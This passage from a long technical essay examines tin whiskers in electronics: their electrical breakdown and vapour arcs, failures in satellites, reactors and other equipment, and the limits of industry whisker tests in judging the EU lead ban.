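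They used two methods to measure the whiskers' electrical properties. For the tests in air, they broke off three needles, laid each across a pair of metal pads and welded both ends down. For the tests in vacuum, they left 20 whiskers where they had grown, inside an electron microscope. They pressed one tungsten tip into the tin at the root and touched the whisker's far end with another. In both cases they raised the voltage until the whisker failed or the instrument reached its limit. The averages were:

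| | Welded needles in air | Probed needles in vacuum | Probed nodule-type whiskers in vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 0.25–0.32 µm | 0.15–0.5 µm | 0.5–4.5 µm |
| Breakdown voltage | 12.5 V | 11.2 V | 10.1 V |
| Highest current | 3.5 mA | 0.003 mA | 0.5 mA |

These similar voltages measure slightly different things. The welded needles conducted from the start because the welds bypassed the oxide, and 12.5 V is the average at which they broke apart. The probed whiskers usually carried almost no current until the oxide broke down. Needles then failed abruptly, while nodule-type whiskers failed more gradually. The researchers think the extra oxygen on the nodule-type whiskers' surfaces slowed the breakdown. These whiskers also carried more current, mostly because they were thicker. Their copper content, about twice that of the needles, explains only a small part of the difference.

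The highest current in needles was about a thousand times greater in air than in vacuum. Cooling by the air, which is Skwarek and colleagues' explanation, is unlikely to be the main reason. A needle 0.3 µm thick and 17 µm long has a resistance of about 27 ohms, so by the melting formula it should carry about 3 mA even in a vacuum. The probed needles failed at about 11 V and 0.003 mA. This implies a total resistance of nearly 4 million ohms, almost all of which must have been at the contact.

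The instrument took a reading every 500 microseconds, so it could easily have missed a surge of current after the oxide broke. The vacuum figures for needles are therefore better evidence of how poorly a light contact conducts than of how much current a needle can carry. Testing welded needles in a vacuum would separate the effect of the air from that of the contact.

Thicker whiskers fit the formula better. Those more than 3 µm thick carried 10 to 100 mA, and two survived 100 mA, the instrument's limit. The paper's conclusions attribute the 100 mA result to ambient air, but its results section lists these whiskers among those probed in vacuum. They were also short, and the formula would allow more than 500 mA through a whisker 4 µm thick and 17 µm long.

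Vapour arcs are more dangerous in a vacuum. Skwarek and colleagues do not account for them when they conclude that whiskers are less of a risk in the parts of a spacecraft exposed to vacuum. They reason that whiskers grow shorter and thinner there and melt at lower currents. Their conclusion may be true of ordinary shorts.

### How a vapour arc starts

If a circuit can deliver a large current almost instantly, the whisker may boil before the molten tin pulls apart. The voltage then strips electrons from the tin atoms, turning the vapour into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that conducts very well. Electrons strike the positive conductor and tin ions strike the negative one, heating both surfaces and releasing more metal, so the arc can continue long after the whisker has gone.

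Van Westerhuyzen and colleagues reported such an arc in 1992, after whiskers in a relay blew 10-ampere fuses during a vacuum test. According to Han, they reproduced it with gold wires and drew about 250 amperes for 12 to 14 milliseconds. They succeeded only after replacing their laboratory power supply with lead-acid batteries.

In *Understanding Tin Plasmas*, Mason and Eng (2007) of the Aerospace Corporation measured how little voltage is needed to start an arc, using batteries and tin wires 25 to 50 µm thick in place of whiskers. In a vacuum, a 4-volt supply was enough, which is less than many logic circuits use. The arc started because the voltage across the gap briefly rose above the supply voltage as the wire broke. Tin arcs in a vacuum can carry tens to hundreds of amperes.

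Arcs at such low voltages are very brief. Mason and Eng's formula gives a minimum duration of about 3 microseconds for a 4-volt supply and about 9 milliseconds for a 28-volt one. This difference is one reason power circuits are at greater risk than logic circuits. Power circuits also have the low resistance needed to feed a large current.

NASA had found more than 10,000 whiskers in the Shuttle's electronics and initially considered the risk extremely low, so Mason and Eng then tried 28 V at normal atmospheric pressure. The arc in air destroyed tin and the copper beneath it. Molten tin repeatedly reconnected the circuit, carrying about 56 amperes, and a 10-ampere fuse blew after 105 milliseconds. Mason and Eng concluded that the danger in air at 28 V was comparable to that in a vacuum, or possibly worse.

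This conclusion is hard to apply to ordinary whiskers because even the thinnest wire had more than 150 times the cross-section of a whisker 2 µm thick. It could therefore carry more current and supply more vapour. Han used real whiskers, fixing them between tin-plated copper electrodes and applying up to 50 V from batteries. The pressure ranged from sea-level pressure down to about 4% of that, or 30 torr.

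Arcs started across this whole range, but at sea-level pressure they died out quickly because air absorbs an arc's heat and its gases are harder to ionise than tin. One arc at 50 V lasted about 0.3 milliseconds and did little damage to the electrodes. At about 70 torr, one arc lasted 440 milliseconds and melted the copper electrodes.

The best predictor of whether an arc would start was the current that would flow if the whisker didn't melt, which is the voltage divided by the total resistance of the whisker and the circuit. Above 3.1 amperes, every whisker started an arc. Between 1.1 and 3.1 amperes, some did and some didn't. Han fitted this formula for the probability p, where m is that current in amperes:

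$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.75 - 1.89m}}$$

For the 36-ohm whisker on a 28-volt battery, m is about 0.8 and the probability of an arc is about 4%, so the whisker would probably melt without one. A whisker 5 µm thick and 0.5 mm long has a resistance of about 3 ohms, and an arc would be almost certain. Han's test pressures were still far higher than those in space, so the formula may not hold there.

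The supply must also respond quickly to start an arc. Four whiskers with resistances of 5 to 8 ohms started no arcs on a 20-volt laboratory supply rated at 50 amperes, because its current rose so slowly that the whiskers melted and broke first. A test with such a supply could wrongly suggest that a battery-powered circuit is safe.

Vapour arcs are especially dangerous in spacecraft, where there is little or no air to quench them and the power systems can deliver large currents. A fuse may stop the arc, but it also cuts off the equipment it protects, and no technician can replace it. Engineers have blamed vapour arcs for the loss of at least three satellites, all before the European ban on lead took effect.

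## Which systems have failed, and which failures can be blamed on the ban?

Tin whiskers have disabled satellites, shut down a nuclear reactor and led to a recall of heart pacemakers. Nearly all the well-documented failures happened before July 2006, in equipment that contained pure tin although tin-lead was still legal. None of the failures described below has been confirmed to result from RoHS. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the ban was harmless, because NASA's public lists contain no failures dated after 2006.

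### Eight satellites

The best-known failures were in eight communications satellites listed on NASA's web page *Whisker Failures*, which collects public reports. All eight were HS 601s, a model built by Hughes, whose satellite business later became part of Boeing. They went into orbit between August 1992 and December 1995, so the European ban can't have influenced their design.

Each satellite had two control processors, one of them a spare. These computers kept the antennas pointing at the Earth and the solar panels at the Sun. Each processor was turned on and off by a relay, an electrically operated switch, with pure tin plating. A whisker that reached from a relay terminal to the relay's metal case could cause a short circuit and blow the processor's fuses. A satellite that lost both processors could no longer do its job.

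| Satellite | Launched | First processor failed | Second processor failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy VII | October 1992 | June 1998 | November 2000 |
| Galaxy IV | June 1993 | Undated, not from whiskers | May 1998 |
| Solidaridad 1 | November 1993 | April 1999 | August 2000 |
| Galaxy IIIR | December 1995 | April 2001 | January 2006 |
| Optus B1 | August 1992 | May 2005 | None listed |
| DBS-1 | December 1993 | July 1998 | None listed |
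| DirecTV 3 | June 1995 | May 2002 | None listed |
| PAS-4 | August 1995 | 1998 | None listed |

The table has 11 processor failures, not counting Galaxy IV's first failure. NASA suspects that whiskers caused all 11, but nobody has seen any of these whiskers.

### The loss of Galaxy IV

Galaxy IV, a satellite operated by PanAmSat, relayed signals across the whole United States. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 19 May 1998, its control processor failed, and so did the automatic switch to the spare. According to a PanAmSat statement in RF Current (1998), a broadcast engineering newsletter, the satellite began to rotate and lost its fixed orientation. Engineers could still send it commands, but they never restored service, and two days later they moved it to a higher orbit.

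CBS News' *Glitch Zaps Pagers* (1998) reported that the United States had 40 to 45 million pager users and estimated that 80% to 90% of them lost service. Those affected included emergency crews, the FBI and many doctors. In the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Problem Cuts Service to 90% of Pagers*, a Los Angeles cardiologist described having to spend the night at the hospital because staff weren't allowed to make certain decisions without calling first.

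Many petrol pumps stopped accepting cards. According to *Storms from the Sun* (Carlowicz, 2002), National Public Radio stations also went silent for several minutes and airlines lost some of their weather data.

Many services failed together because most paging companies used the same satellite. They had considered backup systems but found them too expensive for such an unlikely event. One company, SkyTel, had reserved capacity on Galaxy VII, and the receivers for its one-way pagers switched over automatically. PanAmSat moved another satellite, Galaxy VI, into Galaxy IV's position, and most customers had service again within days. Galaxy VII lost its own first processor less than four weeks after Galaxy IV failed.

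Sources disagree about which of Galaxy IV's processors failed first. NASA lists the failure not caused by whiskers as the first. In a statement reproduced in Energy Daily's *HS 601 Satellite Launches Ready To Resume* (1998), Hughes called it the second and described it as random. Both accounts could be right if the spare had failed earlier without anyone noticing. A whisker would then have disabled the processor in use on 19 May, with no working spare to take over. PanAmSat never explained what had happened to the spare. Carlowicz reports that some satellite engineers privately blamed whiskers for that failure too.

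### How engineers reached the diagnosis

Nobody could retrieve the relay from an orbit about 36,000 km up, so Hughes had to infer the cause. Its engineers and outside experts established that a short inside a processor had blown fuses on each of Galaxy IV, Galaxy VII and DBS-1, then narrowed the probable source down to the tin-plated relay. Laboratory tests on spacecraft components supported this conclusion.

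A whisker could cause the short only if the relay had pure tin plating, a gap in its protective coating and a grounded case. The tin also had to be under local stress, and the whisker had to grow far enough in the right direction. In December 1998 Hughes president Chuck Noski blamed one flaw in the relay's design and another in its installation, according to RCR Wireless' *Hughes' Lessons Learned in '98 Could Mean Better Satellites to Come*. He suggested that the company's engineers had perhaps become "too comfortable."

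Three space scientists, Dan Baker, Geoff Reeves and Joe Allen, suggested a different explanation in *Disturbed space environment may have been related to pager satellite failure* (1998). They pointed to the unusually large number of fast electrons around the Earth in the weeks before the failure. Solar eruptions had accelerated these electrons, which can pass through a satellite's outer shell, collect in the insulation around its wiring and discharge as a spark. Other satellites also had problems that spring. Carlowicz adds that Hughes had a commercial reason to prefer an engineering explanation, since companies can insure against engineering faults and correct them in later designs.

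Later evidence favours the relay as the cause. Processors of the same design kept failing for almost eight years, long after the storms of spring 1998 had passed. According to PanAmSat (2001), Boeing had concluded that the suspect relays were in 601s launched before August 1997. The journalist Tim Furniss wrote in 2000 that Hughes had apparently noticed the problem in 1995 and changed from tin to nickel plating in 1997. NASA's table includes no satellite launched after that change.

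The two explanations are compatible, as Allen pointed out. A whisker could narrow the gap between two conductors and make it easier for a spark to jump. Whiskers are therefore the best explanation for the failures as a group, but the case that they caused any one satellite's failure, including Galaxy IV's, is weaker.

### Forecasts that went wrong

In August 1998 Hughes said that another processor might fail, but that any one satellite was very unlikely to lose both of its processors. By January 2006 three more satellites had lost both.

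The third was Galaxy IIIR. PanAmSat had told the American communications regulator that the satellite was highly unlikely to fail. Goldberg and Neville (2003), in *Supplement to Request for STA*, counted nine whisker failures among 44 processors. Most of the failed processors came from one of the two production sites, but both had failures, so Bridget Neville of PanAmSat used time in orbit to estimate the risk. Neville fitted a normal distribution to the ages at which processors had failed. It put 93% of failures before 7.4 years, the age of Galaxy IIIR's remaining processor, and Neville concluded that this processor was getting safer every day.

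It failed when the satellite had been in orbit for 10.1 years. Optus B1's first processor had lasted longer, 12.8 years. The curve described only the processors that had already failed, so it couldn't show how long the other 35 would last. It may also have left out some of the earlier failures. Neville gave 6.9 years as the longest time before a failure, but by NASA's dates Galaxy VII's second processor had failed after 8.1 years.

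Neville also assumed that if no whisker had caused a short by a certain age, there was no whisker. But whiskers can start growing late, or stop and start again. The relay in Galaxy IIIR's remaining processor came from a lot numbered 1983-16. If that number includes the year of manufacture, the tin was already about 12 years old at launch, so it was much older than its time in orbit.

Whiskers may not have caused this last failure. PanAmSat's *Galaxy IIIR Experiences Anomaly*, issued soon afterwards, says only that the company and Boeing were still investigating.

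### Why the counts differ

Sources give the number of satellites lost as three or four, mostly because they were written at different times. Before January 2006, only Galaxy IV, Galaxy VII and Solidaridad 1 had lost both processors. When Optus B1 lost its first processor in 2005, the magazine Flight International also counted three losses, but it named "Galaxy 9" instead of Galaxy IV, presumably by mistake. An article in the trade magazine Assembly, written after July 2006, still gave the older total of three. The electronics news site Evertiq reports four losses and at least 11 failures, which agrees with NASA's table.

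The total also depends on what counts as a loss. Galaxy IIIR was no longer in primary service and had no value in PanAmSat's accounts when its second processor failed, although the company had expected to use it until early 2009. Galaxy IV lost only one processor to a suspected whisker. So whiskers may have contributed to the loss of four satellites, but they are the suspected cause of both processor failures on only three.

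### Nuclear reactors

Investigators found the whisker itself at the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. On 17 April 2005 a circuit card in the protection system of the Unit 3 reactor wrongly signalled low steam pressure. The reactor shut down automatically from full power, and one of its two emergency cooling trains started. The operator declared an alert, the second lowest of four emergency levels. Dominion Energy (2005) reported no injuries or release of radiation.

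*Reactor Shutdown* (Daddona, 2005) describes how technicians found the cause. The card looked undamaged but kept failing tests. One technician looked at it with a magnifying glass and saw what might have been a stray piece of solder. Under a microscope, they saw a thin metal filament that had grown from a diode to a conducting track on the card. An engineer at the plant said it was lucky that the whisker was still there.

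Dominion then inspected 103 cards and replaced four that showed signs of whiskers. The reactor stayed shut for two weeks, mainly because of unrelated problems, including leaking valves.

Daddona says the card was 97% tin, presumably meaning its finish, but not what the other 3% was. If that was lead, the finish contained the usual minimum and still grew a harmful whisker. This would be an important exception, but the laboratory that analysed the specimen kept its results confidential.

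*Issue 200*, a review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers this event and earlier ones. In September 1999 a faulty relay at the South Texas Project set off a false alarm about the water level in a steam generator, and investigators attributed the fault to tin whiskers. In the other events, at the Dresden and Duane Arnold plants between 1987 and 1997, whiskers grew inside neutron detectors and caused brief false readings of high reactor power. NASA and the NRC describe these only as metal whiskers, so the events are poor evidence about tin finishes.

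Brusse and colleagues describe two more cases in the power industry. At an overseas power station, three relays closed without a command and triggered a shutdown. The relays' supplier, Foxboro, advised customers to replace relays with date codes from 7707 to 9352, which in the usual format means early 1977 to the end of 1993.

In the other case, a 48-volt power supply cut off its output but worked normally when a laboratory tested it. Investigators later found whiskers on the cases of two variable resistors and assumed that a whisker had caused a short and then vaporised. This explanation is plausible, but much less certain than the diagnosis at Millstone.

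The NRC dropped the issue after finding few cases, no upward trend, and no reactor event that was significant for safety. At Millstone the whisker caused an unnecessary shutdown, which is less serious than a whisker blocking a shutdown the reactor needs. The reactor's manufacturer, Westinghouse (2005), accepted that a whisker could block a shutdown but considered it highly unlikely.

### Missiles, radar and pacemakers

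In 1986 the US Air Force linked radar faults in F-15 fighters to whiskers. According to Brusse and colleagues, the whiskers grew on the lids of hybrid packages, small metal cases that hold several chips. Their list also dates whiskers in the Phoenix air-to-air missile to 1986. These grew in a tin-lined box around the target detection system. NASA also mentions the Patriot missile, but the only reference it gives is an article on a plating company's website, so the evidence for that case looks weak.

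Brusse and colleagues list five other missile programmes under code letters. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman reported a more informative case in 2002, when whiskers caused a relay to fail on a military aircraft. The buyer had ordered the relay to a military specification that prohibited pure tin inside, but the relay contained pure tin. A whisker started an arc in air that badly damaged the relay.

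Also in 1986, a manufacturer recalled heart pacemakers because of tin whiskers on the crystal can, the metal case around the crystal that keeps time. NASA's short entry on the recall cites a March 1986 notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, but doesn't give the number of pacemakers or mention any injuries. NASA also lists a 1990 recall of apnea monitors, which raise an alarm when a patient stops breathing, but that recall involved zinc whiskers.

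### The space shuttle

In 2006 NASA had to decide whether to fly space shuttles with whiskers in their flight control electronics. Evertiq describes a test that year in which faulty electronics pointed one of Endeavour's engines in the wrong direction. Engineers later found millions of whiskers, some supposedly 25 mm long, more than twice the length NASA elsewhere describes as rare. The parts had pure tin surfaces, and NASA had approved them before it changed its requirements.

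Whiskers found after a fault may have caused it, but their presence doesn't prove that they did, because they can grow for years in equipment that works normally.

Before Discovery's flight in July 2006, engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, which advised NASA, warned that whiskers could short out control assemblies. NASA's managers replied that the risk was minimal and that the assemblies had backups. The mission succeeded, but one flight is too few to judge a small risk. As the satellites show, a backup protects against an isolated fault but may fail in the same way as the original if it has the same tin-plated part and is the same age.

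### Toyota

Some Toyota cars crashed between 2005 and 2010, reportedly after accelerating without the driver's intention. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated for ten months with a large group of NASA engineers and found no electronic defect that explained the crashes.

In September 2011, three whisker specialists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center published a paper about a whisker in the accelerator pedal sensor of a Toyota Camry. They had found whiskers in sensors from several Camrys and thought these could contribute to unintended acceleration. NHTSA replied in 2012 that whiskers were not a plausible explanation and that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota said no data showed its cars to be more prone to whiskers than other makes, and that it designed its systems to reduce the risk.

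There is good evidence that whiskers grew in the pedal sensors, and it is reasonable to worry about them in a part that controls a car's speed, but the evidence that they caused crashes is poor. A short in the sensor doesn't by itself make a car accelerate. Electronic pedals generally send two signals, which the engine computer compares, so the fault has to produce a pair of readings that looks like a real press of the pedal. However, an investigation that finds no electronic cause can't rule out a rare fault that destroys its own evidence.

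RoHS doesn't cover cars, which have their own European rules on lead, and the crashes began before the RoHS deadline. Even if whiskers had caused some of the crashes, they would not be clear evidence against the ban.

### Testing the link to RoHS

To blame RoHS for a whisker failure, an investigator would have to find the whisker and establish when and why the manufacturer chose a tin finish. The date of the failure is a poor guide, because a relay made in 1980 might fail in 2010 for reasons unconnected with the ban. But a part plated in 2004 might have a tin finish because its maker was already preparing for the deadline.

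The ban cannot have caused most of these failures, because the equipment was made before it. The satellites, the pacemakers and the F-15 radars were in use years before the directive became law in 2003, and Foxboro's suspect relays were at least nine years old by then. Brusse and colleagues also include germanium transistors made in about 1960, in which whiskers grew from the inside of the metal case to the connections.

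The manufacturers of these products could legally have used tin-lead, and Arnold had recommended it in 1959. Some engineers may not have known about whiskers, and others probably thought the risk was acceptable. Some buyers also received pure tin even though they had expressly forbidden it, as with the relay that Northrop Grumman reported. The ban did not cause these failures, but they are relevant to its risks because they show what pure tin can do.

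Failures from the last few years before the ban are harder to classify. In 2003 an employee of the electronics manufacturer Sanmina-SCI described radio equipment that had failed after about a year. Whiskers from the lids had fallen all over the circuits. The customer had specified lids with matte tin, a dull finish less prone to whiskers than bright tin. Brusse and colleagues don't explain this choice. The customer may have wanted a lead-free product or may simply have liked the finish.

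Some writers at the time connected whiskers with lead-free electronics too readily. The satellites had been built with pure tin for other reasons, but Assembly described whiskers as a significant problem only since manufacturers had started switching to lead-free solder. Scientists discovered whiskers before engineers adopted lead as the remedy, but Daddona dated the discovery to after engineers tried to reduce the amount of lead in circuits.

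Assembly reports one field failure that the switch to lead-free parts clearly caused, but it didn't involve whiskers. A telecommunications manufacturer accidentally put lead-free chips on boards meant for tin-lead solder. The solder balls under the chips needed 250 to 260 °C to melt properly, but the production line heated the boards to only 220 °C. The chips stuck at first but came off after the equipment went into service. The story is an anecdote rather than a documented investigation. It comes from an executive whose company sold hand-held lead detectors, and it doesn't name the manufacturer.

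According to a popular story, Swatch had to recall watches because of tin whiskers after it changed to lead-free solder. NASA's list of public failures has no entry for Swatch. That doesn't disprove the story, but the story should not count as evidence against RoHS until someone produces a recall notice, company accounts or a laboratory report to support it.

### What the public record leaves out

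Brusse and colleagues thought they had collected at least 80% of the published literature on metal whiskers, but only a small fraction of the actual failures. Companies and agencies had told them about many other cases but often did not let them publish the details. Hughes and PanAmSat kept their internal reports private, so outside scientists could not check the diagnosis of Galaxy IV.

The lists are also nearly useless for judging what happened after the ban. Brusse and colleagues finished theirs in April 2006, three months before the ban took effect. NASA's web page is marked as last updated in April 2026, but the newest dated failures on it are from 2006. So most documented cases come from before the ban partly because of when people stopped adding to the lists.

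The published cases are also biased toward equipment that people consider worth investigating. Teams of engineers investigate a failed satellite or reactor, but the owner of a broken telephone or router usually throws it away. RoHS first and most directly changed cheap consumer products, which are the least likely to be examined in a laboratory. Even an examination could miss the cause, because the current that flowed through the whisker may have destroyed it. The published cases therefore can't show whether whiskers have caused many unidentified failures in such products or very few.

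## Can a test show in advance that a finish is safe?

No existing test can show that a tin finish will stay free of dangerous whiskers for ten or twenty years. The electronics industry's standard tests last up to six months and catch some bad finishes. But nobody can convert time in a test chamber into years of use, and manufacturers test so few parts that they would usually miss a rare problem.

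### How the industry agreed on a test

By 2001 component makers expected to replace tin-lead finishes with pure tin, and their customers wanted data on whiskers. Vo and Galyon recall that each customer had different requirements. NEMI, a consortium of electronics companies that later became iNEMI, started a project to agree on common test conditions and, if possible, to find a short test that could predict whisker growth with high confidence. The project agreed on common conditions but did not find a test that could do this.

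The engineers had no complete theory of whisker growth, so they looked for conditions that produced whiskers in experiments. Panashchenko traces the use of temperature cycling to a 2001 paper by Nakadaira and colleagues, who repeatedly heated and cooled several lead-free finishes. Cycling between −55 and +85 °C produced far more whiskers than cycling between −35 and +125 °C, and the narrower range later became part of the standard. Nobody seems to know why Nakadaira's team tried those temperatures, but Panashchenko assumes they came from ordinary reliability tests of finished parts.

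iNEMI's *Test Method for Evaluating Tin Whisker Growth on Plated Surfaces* (2004) proposed three tests: temperature cycling, storage in mild conditions, and storage in damp heat at 60 °C and 93% relative humidity. It came with a warning that it was not a qualification standard.

The consortium then tried the three tests on 15 finishes. *Tin Whisker Test Method Development*, by Schroeder, Bush and colleagues, describes at least 3,000 temperature cycles and 9,000 hours of storage, with electron microscope inspections every 500 cycles or 1,000 hours. Cycling and damp heat could grow whiskers on all the lead-free finishes. Few finishes had whiskers after 10,000 hours in an air-conditioned office, but that is only about 14 months.

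Whisker lengths in short tests could not predict how the finishes would rank, so a manufacturer can't assume that the finish with the shortest whiskers after a few months is the best. Schroeder and colleagues thought incubation time might be a better guide.

JEDEC, a standards body for the semiconductor industry, published the tests in May 2005 as JESD22-A121. In response to the results from the 15 finishes, it lowered the humidity in the damp-heat test to 87% and raised the minimum number of terminals to inspect from 90 to 96.

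A later iNEMI study compared ten combinations of temperature and humidity for up to 625 days. Whiskers grew mostly in or near corroded patches of tin, and those elsewhere were sparse and short. A 2008 revision of the test reduced the damp-heat condition to 55 °C and 85% humidity and let laboratories disregard corroded samples. This makes results easier to compare, but it also excludes the kind of whiskers that corrosion might cause in a humid building or vehicle.

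### What counts as passing

JESD22-A121 describes how to grow and measure whiskers. A companion standard, JESD201, sets the length of the tests and the longest whisker allowed. JEDEC first issued JESD201 in March 2006, four months before the RoHS deadline and about two years after lead-free fine-pitch parts went on sale.

Taiwan Semiconductor's *Whisker Report*, which records the results for one type of diode package, shows what a typical full test involves:

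| | Temperature cycling | Mild storage | Damp heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | −55 to +85 °C, with 10 minutes at each extreme | 30 °C, 60% humidity | 55 °C, 85% humidity |
| Duration | 1,500 cycles (about three weeks) | 4,000 hours (about five and a half months) | 4,000 hours |
| Inspections | Every 500 cycles | Every 1,000 hours | Every 1,000 hours |
| Length limit | 45 µm | 40 µm | 40 µm |

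The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) reissued JEDEC's method as *Test method for measuring whisker growth on tin and tin alloy surface* (2006). A growth counts as a whisker if it is at least 10 µm long and more than twice as long as it is wide. For each of the three tests, the laboratory inspects at least 96 terminals on a separate set of six or more components. It may first heat the components as an assembler would during soldering, because that can change how a finish behaves.

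EIA's *Environmental Acceptance Requirements for Whisker Susceptibility of Pb-Free Alloy Surface Finishes* (2007), a parallel document for resistors, capacitors and similar parts, recommends taking components from three plating lots made a week apart or on different lines. For parts with very few terminals, it recommends testing nine components and 18 terminals. Taiwan Semiconductor also tested nine components, and none failed.

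The limits depend on the product. EIA allows whiskers up to 40 µm long for business equipment such as servers and 67 µm for industrial and consumer products, and consumer products need only 1,000 cycles and 1,000 hours of testing. EIA does not accept pure tin, whatever the test results, for military, aerospace and medical equipment on which lives or missions depend. JEDEC's *Environmental Acceptance Requirements for Tin Whisker Susceptibility of Tin and Tin Alloy* (2008), a revision of JESD201, likewise warns that the method may not be sufficient for military or aerospace use.

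iNEMI's engineers based the 40 µm limit on the spacing of terminals and the behaviour of high-frequency circuits. According to PCD&F's *Tin Whisker Management Guidelines Part 2*, they considered two whiskers growing towards each other, each of which needs to cross only half the gap. They also calculated that whiskers shorter than 75 µm would have a negligible effect on signals up to 20 GHz. They chose 40 µm to leave a safety factor of roughly two, partly because they could not relate the tests to conditions in service. But they accepted a smaller margin for parts with a pitch below 0.65 mm, which are among those for which Hewlett-Packard had sought an exemption.

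Measuring whiskers accurately enough to apply the limit is also difficult. Panashchenko asked seven experienced microscope users to measure whiskers by the standard method, tilting the sample until the whisker is perpendicular to the line of sight. Their average error was 20%. For one nearly upright whisker, their readings averaged 440 µm, but Panashchenko calculated from two images that it was 763 µm long. If the operator can't tilt the sample far enough, the whisker looks shorter than it is, so this error makes a finish look safer.

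Pecht and colleagues describe an automotive specification that also requires suppliers to check the test itself. If a supplier sees no whiskers in cycling or damp heat, it must show that its test can grow them, for example on other samples. Otherwise a faulty chamber could make any finish look good.

### Why nobody can convert test time into service time

For many kinds of failure, engineers can use an acceleration factor, the number that converts time in a harsh test into equivalent time in service. They run parts at several high temperatures until enough have failed, and examine the failures to check that the same process caused them. If heat speeds up that process in the usual way, a graph of the logarithm of lifetime against 1/T is a straight line, and its slope gives the activation energy E. The acceleration factor A is then

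$$A = \exp\!\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

where the temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 125 °C runs about 78 times as fast as service at 55 °C. In that case, 1,000 hours of testing represent almost nine years.

This formula gives a much less useful answer for whiskers. The Brown University group measured an activation energy of 0.37 electronvolts for whisker growth in one kind of film. If that value applied generally, whiskers would grow only about 3.7 times as fast in damp heat at 55 °C as in storage at 25 °C, before accounting for humidity. The 4,000-hour test would then represent about 20 months of storage, which is shorter than the incubation time of some whiskers.

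Even that modest factor is unreliable. NASA's brass strips grew fewer and shorter whiskers at 50 °C than at room temperature, so a hot test of those strips would have been slower than ordinary storage. A likely reason is that heat brings tin atoms to the whisker faster but also makes the tin creep faster, which relieves the stress that drives the whisker's growth. The balance between these effects probably depends on the plating, the metal beneath it and the source of the stress, and no one can yet predict it from theory.

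Researchers have derived a partial acceleration formula for one material, Alloy 42, a mixture of iron and nickel that some manufacturers use for terminals. It expands much less than tin, so temperature changes are a strong source of stress. Panashchenko quotes a formula from an IEC standard in which the number of cycles n falls as the temperature range Δϑ increases:

$$\ln n = 22.2 - 2.8\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\Delta\vartheta}{1\ \text{K}}\right)$$

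Doubling the temperature range reduces the number of cycles needed about sevenfold. By this formula, 1,500 cycles over 140 degrees are equivalent to about 10,400 cycles over 70 degrees, or 29 years if the part heats and cools once a day. But the formula covers only stress from temperature changes, and there is no equivalent for tin on copper, where the intermetallic also stresses the tin.

IEC stated in 2006 that nobody had compared the test conditions with longer exposure in service. Its *Environmental acceptance requirements for tin whisker susceptibility of tin and tin alloy* (2013) reported that there were still no established acceleration factors and no way to predict long-term whisker lengths from the short tests. It added that the tests do not guarantee that whiskers will or will not grow in the field.

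### Comparing the tests with ordinary storage

For a 2009 thesis, Panashchenko compared growth in the test chambers with growth on the shelf. The table gives the longest whisker found on each of three finishes:

| Finish | In the chambers | In ordinary storage |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial tin on copper | 256 µm | None in five years |
| Laboratory tin on copper | 39 µm | 61 µm after 180 days |
| Experimental tin on brass | None in temperature cycling; 194 µm in damp heat | 4,143 µm, within two years after the cycling ended |

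The commercial finish had spent two and a half years at room temperature without growing whiskers. Panashchenko then put 12 samples through 1,000 temperature cycles and two months of damp heat, and left four on the shelf. The treated samples grew roughly 1,900 to 3,000 whiskers per square millimetre. The six samples with a nickel layer under the tin grew the longest whiskers, and all six exceeded JESD201's limits. In this case, the temperature cycling and damp heat seem to have caused a problem that storage did not cause within five years.

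The laboratory finish, by contrast, grew more whiskers at room temperature than under test conditions. Panashchenko divided 21 fresh samples into seven groups of three, kept one group at room temperature and exposed the others to cycling, damp heat or various sequences of the two. After 180 days, the room-temperature group had 42 whiskers per square millimetre, while the other groups had between 5 and 24. Combining the tests in different orders did not make them more predictive.

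On brass, the results depended on which test Panashchenko used. Three samples grew no whiskers during 1,000 temperature cycles or in the following year, but a year later they had about 24 per square millimetre, including one more than 4 mm long. Three other samples grew over ten times as many whiskers in damp heat, but these were much shorter and did not change in a further year of storage. The experiment had no untested samples for comparison, so the cycling may have affected the later growth.

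Panashchenko concluded that the tests can over-predict whisker growth, under-predict it or make little difference, and are not a reliable way to assess future whiskers. That is fair for whisker lengths and numbers, but the three standard tests would have been better at rejecting bad finishes together than separately. The laboratory finish would have passed cycling and damp heat but probably failed the storage test, since its whiskers exceeded 40 µm at room temperature within 149 days. The brass finish would have failed in damp heat. The thesis covered only three finishes and a few samples of each, so it can't show how often the full set of tests would give the right answer.

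### What zero failures can prove

Even a test that reproduced service perfectly would have to include enough parts. Suppose that a share p of all parts would fail it. The probability that n randomly chosen parts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

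| Number tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Terminals on the same component come from the same plating bath, so 96 terminals on six components are weaker evidence than 96 terminals from separate lots.

PCD&F acknowledges that inspectors sometimes had to examine at least 200 terminals to find a whisker problem, and describes the recommended sample size as a compromise to avoid burdening suppliers. If one terminal in 200 had an over-long whisker, a sample of 96 terminals would miss the problem about 62% of the time. If only one terminal in 100,000 had such a whisker, the finish would pass about 99.9% of the time, yet about one in ten machines with 10,000 terminals would contain at least one.

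### Murata's capacitors

Murata, a Japanese component maker, describes capacitors plated with a tin-silver-copper alloy as substantially free of whisker risk. Pecht and colleagues report that Murata tested three samples in each of three conditions: 4,000 hours at 30 °C and 60% humidity, 4,000 hours at 55 °C and 85% humidity, and 1,500 temperature cycles. A sample passed if it had no whisker of 10 µm or more.

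Taken alone, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63% for that condition. If 10% of the capacitors would have failed, all three samples would still have passed 73% of the time. This is not evidence that Murata's failure rate is near 10%. Murata also limited whisker length to a quarter of JESD201's 40 µm, so a pass is more reassuring than one under the usual limit. But three samples are too few to show that the failure rate is as low as a capacitor needs.

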